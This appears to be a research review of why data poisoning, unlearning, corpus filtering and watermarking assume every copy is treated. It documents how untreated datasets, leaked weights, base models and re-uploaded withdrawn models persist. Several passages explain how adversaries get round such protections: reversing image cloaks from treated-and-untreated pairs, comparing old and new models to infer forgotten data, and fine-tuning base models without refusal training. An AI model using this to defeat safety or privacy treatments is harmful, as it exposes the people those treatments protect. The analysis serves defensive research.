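# Must Every Copy Be Protected? Full-Coverage Assumptions in Data Poisoning, Unlearning, Filtering and Watermarking

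## What does it mean to assume that every copy is protected?

Some defenses in machine learning change data, or a trained model, before an unwanted party gets hold of it. People alter their photos so that a model trained on them learns little. Developers delete dangerous text from training data, make a trained model forget part of what it learned, or hide a signal in what it writes. Each of these changes is a treatment. A copy of the data or model is treated if it has received the treatment and untreated if it has not. The term "untreated copy" also includes other material that can stand in for one. Coverage is the share of the relevant copies that are treated. Researchers who test these defenses often make the full-coverage assumption by giving the unwanted party only treated copies.

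Before posting any photo of herself, a woman runs it through a program that makes small changes to the pixels. A company scrapes the photos, trains a face recognition model on them, and finds that the model cannot pick her out on a street camera. Then a friend who has never heard of the program posts a picture of her from a birthday party and tags her by name. The company now has an unaltered picture of her face with her name attached. Whether that one picture is enough to identify her depends on how the company's model uses it. But a protection rate measured on people with no unaltered photos online no longer applies to her.

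### Four kinds of treatment

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, called such pixel changes cloaks. Their program uses a feature extractor, a network that turns each face photo into a list of numbers, with similar lists for photos of the same person. The program searches for the alteration that brings the list for the user's photo closest to the list for a photo of somebody else, while keeping the visible change under a fixed limit. A recognition model trained on the cloaked photos ties the user's name to the wrong features, so it matches ordinary photos of her to another person. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, instead add noise that brings a model's training error on an item close to zero. Training adjusts a model only as far as there is error left to reduce, so the model learns almost nothing from that item. The noise shifts no pixel value by more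 than 8 steps out of 255. For both methods, the untreated copy is the original photo or any other ordinary photo of the same person or kind of object.

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set. The data to forget are the forget set, D_f, and the training data to keep are the retain set, D_r. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, write the usual method as a search for the weights θ that minimize L_f(θ; D_f) + γ L_r(θ; D_r). The loss L_f falls as the model performs worse on the forget set, L_r falls as it performs better on the retain set, and γ sets the balance between them. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that "unlearning" now covers two aims, removing the influence of data from a model's weights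 and suppressing content in its outputs. Researchers usually judge removal by comparison with a model retrained from scratch without the forget set, but retraining a large model is often too expensive. In the simplest case, an untreated copy is the model as it was before the update. It can also be a near-duplicate, a text in the retain set with almost the same content as a forgotten document, which leaves that content in the training data.

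Filtering acts earlier, on the training corpus. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) sought to build language models that lack knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. They checked every document against a list of suspicious terms, in one version passed part of the flagged material to a small classifier, and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on what was left. Here the treatment is deletion, so an untreated copy is a target document that the filter missed, and coverage is the filter's recall, the share of target documents it removes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) attributes the difficulty of filtering to scale, which forces developers to rely on cheap and imperfect labels, and cites a filter with 98% recall and 44% precision. Such a filter leaves one in fifty target documents in the corpus, and more than half of what it deletes is not target material. *DETER* (2026)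 notes that the missed documents remain available for ordinary training.

A watermark is a hidden, machine-detectable signal placed in content to show where it came from. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google built into its Gemini chatbot. A language model writes by drawing one token at a time, a word or a piece of a word, from a probability distribution. SynthID-Text combines the last four tokens with a secret key to get a random seed, uses the seed to score a batch of candidate tokens, and picks one by a knockout tournament in which the higher score advances. A detector with the key recomputes the scores, which are higher on average for watermarked text. The untreated copy is text from a model whose operator applies no watermark. It counts as a copy because a person who wants unmarked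 machine text can use it instead, even if it doesn't duplicate any watermarked text. Such alternatives are common among image generators. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) examined 50 widely used ones and found adequate watermarking in 38% of them.

Coverage also depends on which copies one counts. Huang and colleagues treated only the bird pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The network they trained on the collection failed on birds and handled the other classes much as before. They had treated only 10% of the collection, but the network failed on birds because they had treated 100% of the bird pictures. For the woman with the cloaked photos, the relevant copies are the pictures of her that the company can link to her name, and other people's pictures make little difference.

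### Who is the attacker?

Papers on cloaks and unlearnable examples use conflicting names for the same parties. The methods come from research on data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts somebody else's training data, and many researchers kept the old roles. Shan and colleagues call the users "attackers" and the companies that track them "targets". Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, call the user the attacker and the model trainer the defender. They note that this is odd, since the trainer is the one who "aims to breach the user's privacy". Huang and colleagues instead use "defender" for the person with the photos. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) uses the terms "protector" and "hacker".

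From here on, "protector" means the party that applies the treatment and "adversary" means the party that the treatment should stop, whatever a given paper calls them. Neither word implies that the party is right or wrong. The adversary may be a company acting within the law. In unlearning, the protector is usually the company that runs the model, and the adversary may be a curious customer.

### Three gaps that look alike

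Researchers use phrases such as "clean data" and "leaked images" for situations that give an adversary quite different things.

The adversary may have an untreated copy of a photo that the protector treated, perhaps because a scraper saved it before the cloaking program existed. The adversary can use that copy as it is, and can also compare it with the treated version to see exactly what the treatment changed. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies adversaries who have items in both forms, and calls this protection leakage. From enough pairs, an adversary can learn to reverse the treatment on photos that it has only in treated form.

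The birthday photo differs because it has no cloaked version and shares only a face with the cloaked photos. Shan and colleagues simulate this situation in their main test of leaked photos with a decoy account. They split a user's pictures into two separate sets, cloak one, and give the tracker the other set uncloaked. Huang and colleagues do something similar when they treat a random part of a training set and leave the rest clean. Such clean items can come from the same person, the same source or only the same distribution. Wang and colleagues' examples are data collected before the protection existed, party photos taken by other guests, and pictures of art taken in a gallery.

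An adversary can easily move from one of these situations to the other, though, because the protection tools are public. Anyone who has the birthday photo can run it through the same program to get a cloaked version, which gives them a pair. Wang and colleagues get all their pairs this way. Their adversary starts without the original of any protected item and has only similar clean items and access to the tool.

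An earlier, untreated version of a model gives an adversary answers to compare with the new model's, though not the photos or documents themselves. If the old model assigns a record's correct label a high probability and the new one does not, the drop is a hint that the record was in the forget set. Researchers disagree about whether an adversary can make this comparison. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) allows access only to the final model and calls that the more realistic case. One reason, according to *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026), is that compliance typically requires the operator to take the original offline immediately. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) lets the adversary query both models, and *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) defends the same choice by arguing that users can often access both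 to confirm a deletion.

Each side is probably right about some systems. An operator can overwrite a model that runs only on its own servers, but not weights that strangers have downloaded. Developers sometimes release the untreated model on purpose. O'Brien and colleagues released the model they trained on unfiltered data alongside the filtered ones so that others could study the difference.

A result for one of these gaps is weak evidence about the others. A cloak might work when the adversary adds ten ordinary photos of the user to its training set, but fail if the adversary turns those ten photos into pairs and trains a cleaning program on them.

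### Two questions a test can ask

Let T be the set of treated items, U the set of untreated items, and A(S) the accuracy on ordinary test images of a model trained on the set S. A researcher can ask whether the adversary's model is still inaccurate when trained on all the items, meaning that A(T ∪ U) is low. Or the researcher can ask how much adding the treated items to the untreated ones changes accuracy, which is the treated items' marginal contribution, A(T ∪ U) − A(U).

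A defense can succeed when judged by the marginal contribution of the protected data and still fail when judged by the system as a whole. Huang and colleagues trained one network on a mixed set of images, 80% of them treated with error-minimizing noise, and another on the clean 20% alone. The first reached about 87% accuracy and the second 84%. The researchers conclude that the good performance on the mixed set "may not be a failure of the error-minimizing noise". This is fair as a statement about marginal contribution, since the treated images added little, but an adversary who wanted a working classifier still has one.

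Which question matters depends on what the protector wants. A photographer who objects to her pictures improving a commercial model can be content if their marginal contribution is near zero, whatever the model learns from other people's work. But the woman in the opening example is not protected if the company learned enough from her friend's photo, even if it learned nothing from her own cloaked photos. *Unlearnable Clusters* reports that fully treated classes contribute almost nothing to training, and infers that "only those who adopt the technique will get protected". Her case is worse than this implies, because she adopted the technique and may still be unprotected.

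Later work on unlearnable examples tends to focus on the marginal contribution of the treated items, meaning how much they add to what a model learns from the clean ones. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) compares training on mixed data with training on the clean part alone, and counts similar accuracy as success. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) aim for a stricter result, in which adding the treated items pulls accuracy below what the clean items achieve alone. That would make the marginal contribution negative.

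The same distinction applies to watermarking, unlearning and filtering. A detector may catch every watermarked text and still be unable to distinguish human writing from the output of a model that doesn't add watermarks. Bogen and colleagues point out that even a model retrained without a given set of pictures can produce something that resembles them, because it generalizes from the rest of its data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the biology missing from their training data when it was included in the prompt.

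### How much full coverage asks for

Some researchers state the assumption openly. *Unlearnable Clusters* assumes that the released dataset is "100% protected" and argues that there is no reason not to use a reliable technique everywhere, giving the example of a social media company that applies it to all its users' uploads. Zhang and colleagues call the same requirement "hardly practical". Shan and colleagues first assume that a user cloaks every picture, but concede that this may be "too strong an assumption" because newspapers and websites also publish pictures of the user. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) still says the standard setting is to protect the entire training set, and tests partial protection as an additional experiment.

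Treating every copy becomes harder as the number of copies grows. Suppose each copy has a 0.99 chance of receiving the treatment, independently of the others. The chance that all n copies receive it is 0.99 to the power n, which is 0.37 for 100 copies and 0.007 for 500. With 500 copies, five go untreated on average. To have a 50% chance of covering all 500, the protector would need a success rate of about 0.9986 per copy. For a 95% chance, the rate would have to be about 0.9999, or one miss in ten thousand.

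Real misses are not independent, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly a small failure rate adds up. The friend who does not know about cloaking will post photos of the next party too. A filter whose word list omits a branch of virology may miss much of that branch, and an image generator without a watermark leaves all its pictures unmarked. *DETER* lists missed subdomains among the effects its experiments leave unresolved.

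Clustering of this kind can make full coverage more common than the formula suggests, while making the failures worse. Suppose a hundred people have 500 photos each, and 99 of them have every photo treated while one has none treated. Coverage per photo is still 99%. But 99 people have full coverage, when fewer than one would be expected to if each photo were treated independently, and the remaining person has no protection.

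The number of copies also grows over time, and a protector cannot treat the ones that other people already have. Wang and colleagues write that protection has "a time and space dimension". A photo that somebody scraped last year stays unprotected even if its owner cloaks today's uploads, and gallery visitors can take new, untreated photos of a painting even if every image of it online has been treated.

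## How often do untreated copies of data stay in circulation?

When a dataset's creators withdraw it or publish a cleaned version, they usually cannot tell how many people still have the old one. Researchers therefore count what they can see, such as papers that use a withdrawn dataset, websites that still offer it, or repeated text in copies of the web.

### Withdrawn datasets

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) studied three datasets of images of people. Labeled Faces in the Wild (2007) is a test for programs that decide whether two photos show the same person. MS-Celeb-1M is Microsoft's set of face images, and DukeMTMC is video footage for tracking people across several cameras. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC took them offline in April 2019, after an outside investigation criticized how they had collected the data and how others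 were using it.

To find out who still used the data, Peng and colleagues listed the datasets and models others had derived from each collection, and gathered papers that cited any of them. Peng then reviewed 946 of these papers and recorded which data each one used. This sample included about a fifth of the citing papers for the two withdrawn collections. It contained 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives in papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawal, and 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives. If the sample is representative, the totals for 2020 are about 270 and 370. The researchers treat all their counts as lower bounds because they kept finding derivatives that were not on their list. Published papers also contain little information about use inside companies.

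Some of the 2020 papers may report work that began before April 2019, so these figures do not show that anyone obtained the data after its withdrawal. But doing so would have been easy. Peng and colleagues found the original MS-Celeb-1M on Academic Torrents and Archive.org, and five derived datasets that still contained its images. They found no surviving source for the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets with its images were still available. Researchers used DukeMTMC-ReID, a derived dataset of cropped pictures of the people in the videos, much more often than the original. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020), a blog post, cites a count of more than 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal, 116 of them through derived datasets.

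The creators also gave users little reason to stop using the datasets. Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologized for violating research ethics rules, but not through an official channel. The MS-Celeb-1M license, which prohibited redistribution, disappeared along with the website. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), there is no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset, and three of six well-known withdrawals came without explanation.

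Withdrawn scientific papers are easier to count, because a public database, Retraction Watch, lists them. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched peS2o, a corpus of scientific papers for training language models, for 38,422 retracted papers by matching titles and years. About 12,200, or one in three, were in the corpus. In health and biology the share was 48%. In a sample of 145 of the papers found, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the corpus. The missing papers may never have been in peS2o, so their absence does not show that anyone removed them. An AI model did all the reading and checking for this part of the study, and Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool, so an independent repeat would be useful.

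Gracia also drew 400 retracted papers at random and looked up later citations of the 397 that appear in OpenAlex, a citation database. Other researchers had cited 53% of them at least a year after the retraction. The median was one such citation per paper, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 total.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, each with a short text. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,000 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in it (404 Media, *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*). According to LAION (2024), the nonprofit that made the list, the researchers validated 1,008 working links. LAION withdrew the list on the day the researchers' report came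 out and urged everyone who had a copy to delete it or clean it.

In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Two child protection organizations had supplied more than 16 million hashes, which are short fingerprints of known abuse images and their web addresses, and the Stanford researchers had supplied some more. LAION compared these with hashes it had computed for its own images in early 2023, so nobody had to open an image to find a match. It removed 2,236 matching links. LAION calls this a strict upper bound on the links to such material, but the bound covers only images that the organizations or the researchers already knew about.

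LAION estimated that about 1,228 of the 2,236 links no longer worked. A dead link prevents new downloads but does not remove the copies that a laboratory saved in 2022. David Thiel, who led the Stanford study, told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset certainly had abuse material, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to keep it out.

LAION recommends that people with an old copy compare it with the new list and delete every entry missing from the new one. Such a comparison could have exposed the illegal links, so LAION removed many other entries at the same time, about 65 million in the larger of its two new versions. As a result, only about one deleted entry in 29,000 is an illegal link.

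Deleting or cleaning old copies was voluntary. The Stanford researchers had asked anyone with training sets built from LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned, Fortune (2023) reported. Eight months later, LAION was still urging laboratories to move to the new version. The researchers also wanted developers to stop distributing models trained on the old data where feasible, and Runway removed one such model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the sharing site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

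### Archives and opt-outs

LAION could replace its own list, but Common Crawl is less able to change what it has published. This nonprofit releases a new copy of billions of web pages every few weeks, and many language models are trained on data drawn from these snapshots. A website owner can block its crawler, but that affects only later snapshots, so many publishers have asked it to delete the pages it already has. Skrenta (2025), the organization's director, writes in *Setting the Record Straight* that Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools.

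Alex Reisner, who investigated the same archive for The Atlantic, found that no content file had been modified after 2016, according to PPC Land's summary of his article. Yet the New York Times had asked for removal in July 2023, and in December 2024 Common Crawl's lawyer told a group representing Danish publishers that about 50% of its members' content had been removed. The public search tool showed "no captures" for the Times in crawls from 2013 through 2022, although most of those crawls contain its articles. Skrenta denies that Common Crawl lied to publishers. The dispute is over what Common Crawl told them; in both accounts, the old files are unchanged. None of the content that publishers want removed therefore appears to have been deleted from the snapshots already published.

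The Times counts at least 16 million records from its websites in Common Crawl. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that one entry in Common Crawl's opt-out register covers more than 900 news sites. Common Crawl (2025) published the register because many users of its data did not know about the opt-out requests. According to PPC Land, developers have built more than 50 training datasets from Common Crawl's snapshots, and users have downloaded these datasets tens of millions of times. Even if Common Crawl found a way to delete an article, the article would remain in any of those datasets that already included it.

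Developers still train on old snapshots. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a corpus that starts from 104 Common Crawl snapshots with a cutoff at the end of 2024. Those snapshots may include years of earlier articles from a publisher that began blocking the crawler in 2024.

*The Stack*, from the open research project BigCode, is a collection of public source code for training language models. Code owners can opt out through a formal procedure, but a request can take years to have an effect. Version 1.2 leaves out code whose owners had objected by 9 February 2023, and version 1.3 extends this to objections made before 29 July 2026. A programmer who objected in March 2023 had to wait more than three years for a version in that series without their code.

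Publishing a new version also leaves the old copies on other people's disks unchanged. According to The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, users of The Stack must agree to update their copies, and had downloaded it 50,200 times by May 2023. One user can download a dataset many times, so there are fewer copies than downloads, but outsiders can't check which users updated. In *Legal issue(s)*, on Hugging Face, the programmer arborelia complained that the site still distributed version 2.0.1 after arborelia's code had disappeared from version 2.1, and that StarCoder2, a code-writing model, had been trained on the older version.

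BigCode also checks that the person who asks for removal owns the repositories in question (the folders in which programmers publish their projects), so a request does not seem to cover copies of the same files in other programmers' repositories. Those copies would be easy to find in Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, a successor with code from 224 million repositories, because it stores each identical file once and lists every repository that contains it.

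The Stack v3 comes in a training edition, with personal data redacted, and an untreated full edition, whose raw files may contain email addresses, login details and access keys. The full edition is meant for developers who want to apply their own filters. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* notes that the maintainers remove opted-out code in later patch releases, so anyone with an earlier release still has it.

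Gracia directly measured coverage for corrections to European Union law. When the EU finds an error in a published act, it issues a correction and leaves the original publication unchanged. Gracia checked 2,082 such corrections in EurlexResources, a legal training dataset, and found the erroneous wording still in place for 1,989 (95.5%), so coverage was under 5%. The figure comes from a revised search rule that passed its accuracy check after the first version failed. Nearly all of these errors probably remain because the dataset contains the acts as first published. Gracia found no corrections in the parts checked. Nobody was trying to hide anything, and the dataset builders were not looking for corrections. Coverage may be higher for removal requests when builders look for them.

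### Duplicates inside web corpora

Even if everyone used the latest version of a dataset, a text removed from one web address could still be in it under another. Developers have good figures on repeated text because they usually remove duplicates before training to avoid wasting computation. They find exact duplicates by computing a fingerprint of each document and looking for matches, but near-duplicates take more work to find.

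*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a description of a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, gives the details of a common method called MinHash. The program turns each document into the set of all its five-word sequences. For two documents with sets A and B, the similarity J is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two documents count as near-duplicates if J is at least 0.8. Comparing every pair in full would take too long, so the program condenses each set to 64 numbers, chosen so that two documents agree on any one number with probability J. It arranges the numbers in 8 groups of 8 and considers only pairs that agree on at least one entire group. The chance of this is 1 − (1 − J⁸)⁸, which is 0.99 for J = 0.9, 0.77 for J = 0.8 and 0.03 for J = 0.5.

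This method misses copies embedded in much longer documents, and those copies matter to a protector. If a document contains the whole of another half its length, J is 0.5, so the program will almost certainly miss the pair, and the threshold would exclude it anyway. In the Polish corpus, the search removed only 418 of 298,102 documents. But when the corpus builders tested a sample of 2,944 documents for containment, about 6% were at least half contained in the rest of the corpus.

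Web corpora have far more duplication. The Olmo 3 developers started with 38.7 billion documents that had passed their first quality filters. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and MinHash reduced these to 9.8 billion. Deleting long passages that recurred across the corpus then brought the total to 9.7 billion. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that, in another web corpus, a search for documents with similar meaning removed 19.4% of those left after MinHash. Methods that compare wording therefore leave many near-duplicates behind.

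The table includes two other collections. *FLUX* (2026) covers just two Common Crawl snapshots from late 2025, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) covers articles from state media.

| Source | Material | Share removed as duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | Web pages from 104 snapshots, up to the end of 2024 | 75% of documents |
| *CuraWeb* | 23.29 billion web documents | 72.4% of documents |
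| *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* | 118 million state media articles | 51% of articles |
| *FLUX* | Web pages from two snapshots, late 2025 | About 34% of tokens |
| *Olmo 3* | 160 million academic PDFs | 2.3% of documents |
| *Wieszcz-XIX* | Polish texts from before 1918 | 0.225% of bytes |

Much of the repetition comes from the crawler visiting the same address many times, so the high rates do not mean that most pages have a copy on another site. In the state media collection, keeping only the latest version of each address cut the English articles from 79 million to 21 million. Articles in other languages fell only from 39 million to 37 million, perhaps because the two parts had already been deduplicated differently. If the owner of a corpus can delete pages from it, a publisher can get all the copies collected from one address removed with a single request. Copies on other sites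 are harder to remove because the publisher first has to find them.

A few heavily copied texts can also produce a high removal rate by themselves. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, of which 249 are unique and 751 are copies of one cookie notice. Removing duplicates leaves 250 documents, a reduction of 75%, even though only one of the 250 texts had copies. The share of documents removed is therefore a poor guide to the chance that a particular text has a copy elsewhere.

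Gracia's study comes closer to that number. Gracia searched FineWeb-2, a large web corpus, for the erroneous wording of 1,764 corrected errors in French and Italian versions of EU law, and had an AI model read up to five candidate pages for each. At least 124 of the errors (7%) appeared there, 113 of them on pages outside the EU's own websites. The rate varied a lot even for this one kind of text, from 2.4% for French to 11% for Italian. These figures are minimums, since some copies may be outside the corpus or on candidate pages the model didn't read.

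Developers remove many duplicates before training, but far from all. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* explains that FineWeb, an English web corpus, is deduplicated only within each snapshot because models trained on data deduplicated across all snapshots performed worse. The same article can therefore appear once in each snapshot. The Olmo 3 developers deduplicated all their data, then deliberately repeated documents they rated as high quality. If an untreated copy of a well-written protected text survives deduplication, a model may be trained on that copy several times.

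### Rates and incidents

Some of these figures are rates with a known denominator. Developers have measured duplication in their own corpora, and Gracia's counts of retracted papers and corrected laws start from complete lists or random samples. Peng and colleagues' counts are lower bounds on academic use of two datasets, chosen because they were the most cited of the withdrawn datasets on their list. Less popular datasets may fall out of use sooner after withdrawal. The evidence on old copies of LAION-5B and outdated versions of The Stack gives no rate, since it consists of a public appeal, a complaint, and a download count that doesn't separate one copy from another.

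Collecting more incidents would not show how often copies of withdrawn datasets survive, because people write about a withdrawal only when it fails. To estimate the frequency, someone would have to sample withdrawn datasets at random and search for surviving copies of each, much as Gracia did with later citations of retracted papers. The result would still be a lower bound, because the search could not cover private hard drives.

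For cloaks, the figure that matters is how many photos of a person other people have posted, and none of these studies counted that. Duplication in web text is a poor substitute because a friend's picture is usually a new photo rather than a copy.

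## How often do untreated copies of models stay in circulation?

A trained model is mostly a file of weights, the numbers set during training, and a copy works as well as the original. Companies that keep the file on their own servers may be able to treat every copy, but developers of open-weight models cannot, because they let anyone download the file.

### Leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers it approved case by case. The next month someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, CyberScoop reported, and copies soon spread by torrent, a form of file sharing with no central server to shut down. Meta could still publish an improved LLaMA, but it could not change the copies already in circulation.

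A model called Miqu appeared on 4chan in 2024. Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leaked version was quantized, meaning it stored each weight with less precision to save space. It still matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most early tests by users, The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported. Mistral had watermarked the file, which may have helped the company trace the leak but did not stop anyone from running the model.

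In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders it trusted. No comparable leak from a major developer seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026. The nearest case is the arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October 2026, after the company found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. The engineer is charged with intercepting conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, according to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026).

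The lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none occurred. The public learned of the LLaMA and Miqu leaks because somebody posted the files publicly. A thief who wanted a model for private use would have no reason to post it, and the developer might never notice the loss.

### Releases of both versions

Developers also publish untreated models on purpose. They first train a language model to continue text from a huge corpus, which produces a base model, and then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Many developers of open-weight models publish both versions. If the treatment is refusal training, the base model is an untreated copy. It is less convenient as an assistant, but a user can train it to follow instructions without training it to refuse.

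People build on these base versions. In a sample of Hugging Face models from *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 2 2B base model has 15 derived models and Qwen3-0.6B-Base has seven. The sample covers only popular models with fewer than 3 billion parameters whose uploaders named the base model, so the real totals are probably higher. There is no reliable count of how many safety-tuned models have a public base version.

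Filtering can also leave both a filtered and an unfiltered model in circulation. O'Brien and colleagues published their unfiltered model for research, but an older model can also stay in use because people like it. Stability AI, which paid for the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, said it used filtered training data for later models, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). But version 1.5 was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face in the summer of 2024, with more than 6 million downloads in a month.

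### Withdrawn models and their descendants

Runway, which had released version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face at the end of that August, eight months after the Stanford report on LAION-5B. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. This explanation gave people who already had the model no particular reason to delete it.

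The model was still on Civitai, another site for sharing models, along with hundreds of derivatives. Civitai told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. On Hugging Face, a user posted a notice, *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, advising others to use something else in place of Runway's page. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports more than 3 million monthly downloads of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 base model on Hugging Face, nine months after the removal. If that figure was current, the downloads came from a copy someone else had uploaded. As with datasets, neither download figure is a count of users.

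Some people deliberately preserve withdrawn models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes models that users moved to Hugging Face after Civitai deleted them. The new pages have names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name does not find them. The people preserving them run a separate website where a visitor can enter a model's old name, old link or hash and get a link to the new copy. A protector could also search by hash, but would find only identical files, because quantizing a model or changing a single weight changes the file's hash.

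Researchers can count a model's descendants when uploaders document them. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and used the uploaders' tags to link each model to its parent. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants, in a family tree of five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantized versions, which are close to plain copies. The other five were fine-tuned, or trained further on new data. A fine-tuned model usually keeps much of what its parent learned but may behave quite differently, so it doesn't always count as an untreated copy.

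These trees leave out any model whose uploader didn't name the parent. About a third of the models had no model card, the page that describes a model and its origin. Laufer and colleagues also found that licenses tend to become more permissive from parent to child, sometimes in conflict with the parent's terms. If a developer's license required users to delete a withdrawn model, that condition could disappear within a generation or two.

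Most models have few descendants. In *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025), 52 of 4,121 models account for 80% of all fine-tuned versions. On average, each of those 52 has about 300 times as many as each of the others. Withdrawing an obscure model may therefore leave little behind, but hundreds of people will have built on a popular one before it is withdrawn. Even so, models at least two steps from the original receive only 7% of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). A hosting site that removed an original, its re-uploads and its direct descendants would probably cut off most new downloads, though it would first have to find the undocumented ones.

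### Unlearning on open-weight models

Researchers who study unlearning need access to the weights, so outside the large companies they mostly use open-weight models. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) argues for a method that needs little compute by pointing to how much retraining takes. Its example is Llama 2 70B, which took about 1.7 million GPU-hours to train and whose weights Meta has published. If somebody made a copy of that model forget a subject, a person who wanted the forgotten material could download the original instead of attacking the new version.

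An experiment on an open-weight model can still test whether a method works, and other researchers can repeat it because they can get the same original. But the definition of unlearning in *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu et al., 2024) only requires the algorithm to turn the original model, M_o, into an unlearned one, M_u. It doesn't cover what happens to M_o afterward.

The knowledge is no longer available through models only if it is absent from every model in R, the set of models that an adversary can obtain or query. If the original model M_o has open weights, it is in R, so a claim that the knowledge is unavailable fails however good the unlearned model M_u is.

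If the developer has the only copy of M_o, unlearning can meaningfully limit what outsiders can get. The developer has to treat the model before releasing it, must not have given early customers the untreated version, and has to delete or guard M_o. It may want to keep M_o, though, in case the unlearning damages other abilities, or as a starting point for a better method later. Other companies' models, which the developer doesn't control, may also contain the same knowledge.

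Keeping the original model, M_o, matters more when the developer wants to remove data than when it wants to suppress outputs. *Position* (2026) argues that much of the work on language models only controls behavior. A company that wants its chatbot to stop explaining how to make a weapon can still achieve this while keeping M_o on a secure server. But if a patient asks the company to remove her medical records, the stored M_o may still contain them.

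### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sometimes orders companies to destroy models they built with improperly obtained data. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which the FTC accused of harvesting Facebook users' data, and names nine similar orders up to January 2025. The orders typically cover any model that a company developed "in whole or in part" with the data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, because a tiny amount of unlawful data is enough to require destroying a whole model.

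Some deletion orders are weaker. The camera maker Ring did not have to delete a model if doing so was "technically infeasible". An order against Amazon over children's Alexa voice recordings barred it from using deleted recordings in future models but let it keep the models it had already trained. As of 2025, no court had ruled on when deletion is an appropriate remedy.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum, a photo storage company that trained face recognition on its users' pictures, 90 days to delete the affected models and confirm this in a statement under penalty of perjury. The company could keep anything it had another legal duty to preserve, such as evidence for a lawsuit, as long as it told the FTC. It could therefore comply and still have an untreated copy in storage. The deletion clause also doesn't mention copies that customers already have, and the Washington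 Legal Foundation (2021) said the settlement left open how the clause affects derived models.

The FTC went further with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Under the December 2023 settlement, Rite Aid had to delete its images and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same, according to the FTC. HIPAA Journal reported that the company had 60 days to identify everyone who had received the images and tell them to delete their copies. Rite Aid could meet that deadline without knowing whether anyone complied. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) points out that the order covered only models trained on the collected data, so Rite Aid did not have to delete the face recognition model it had been using.

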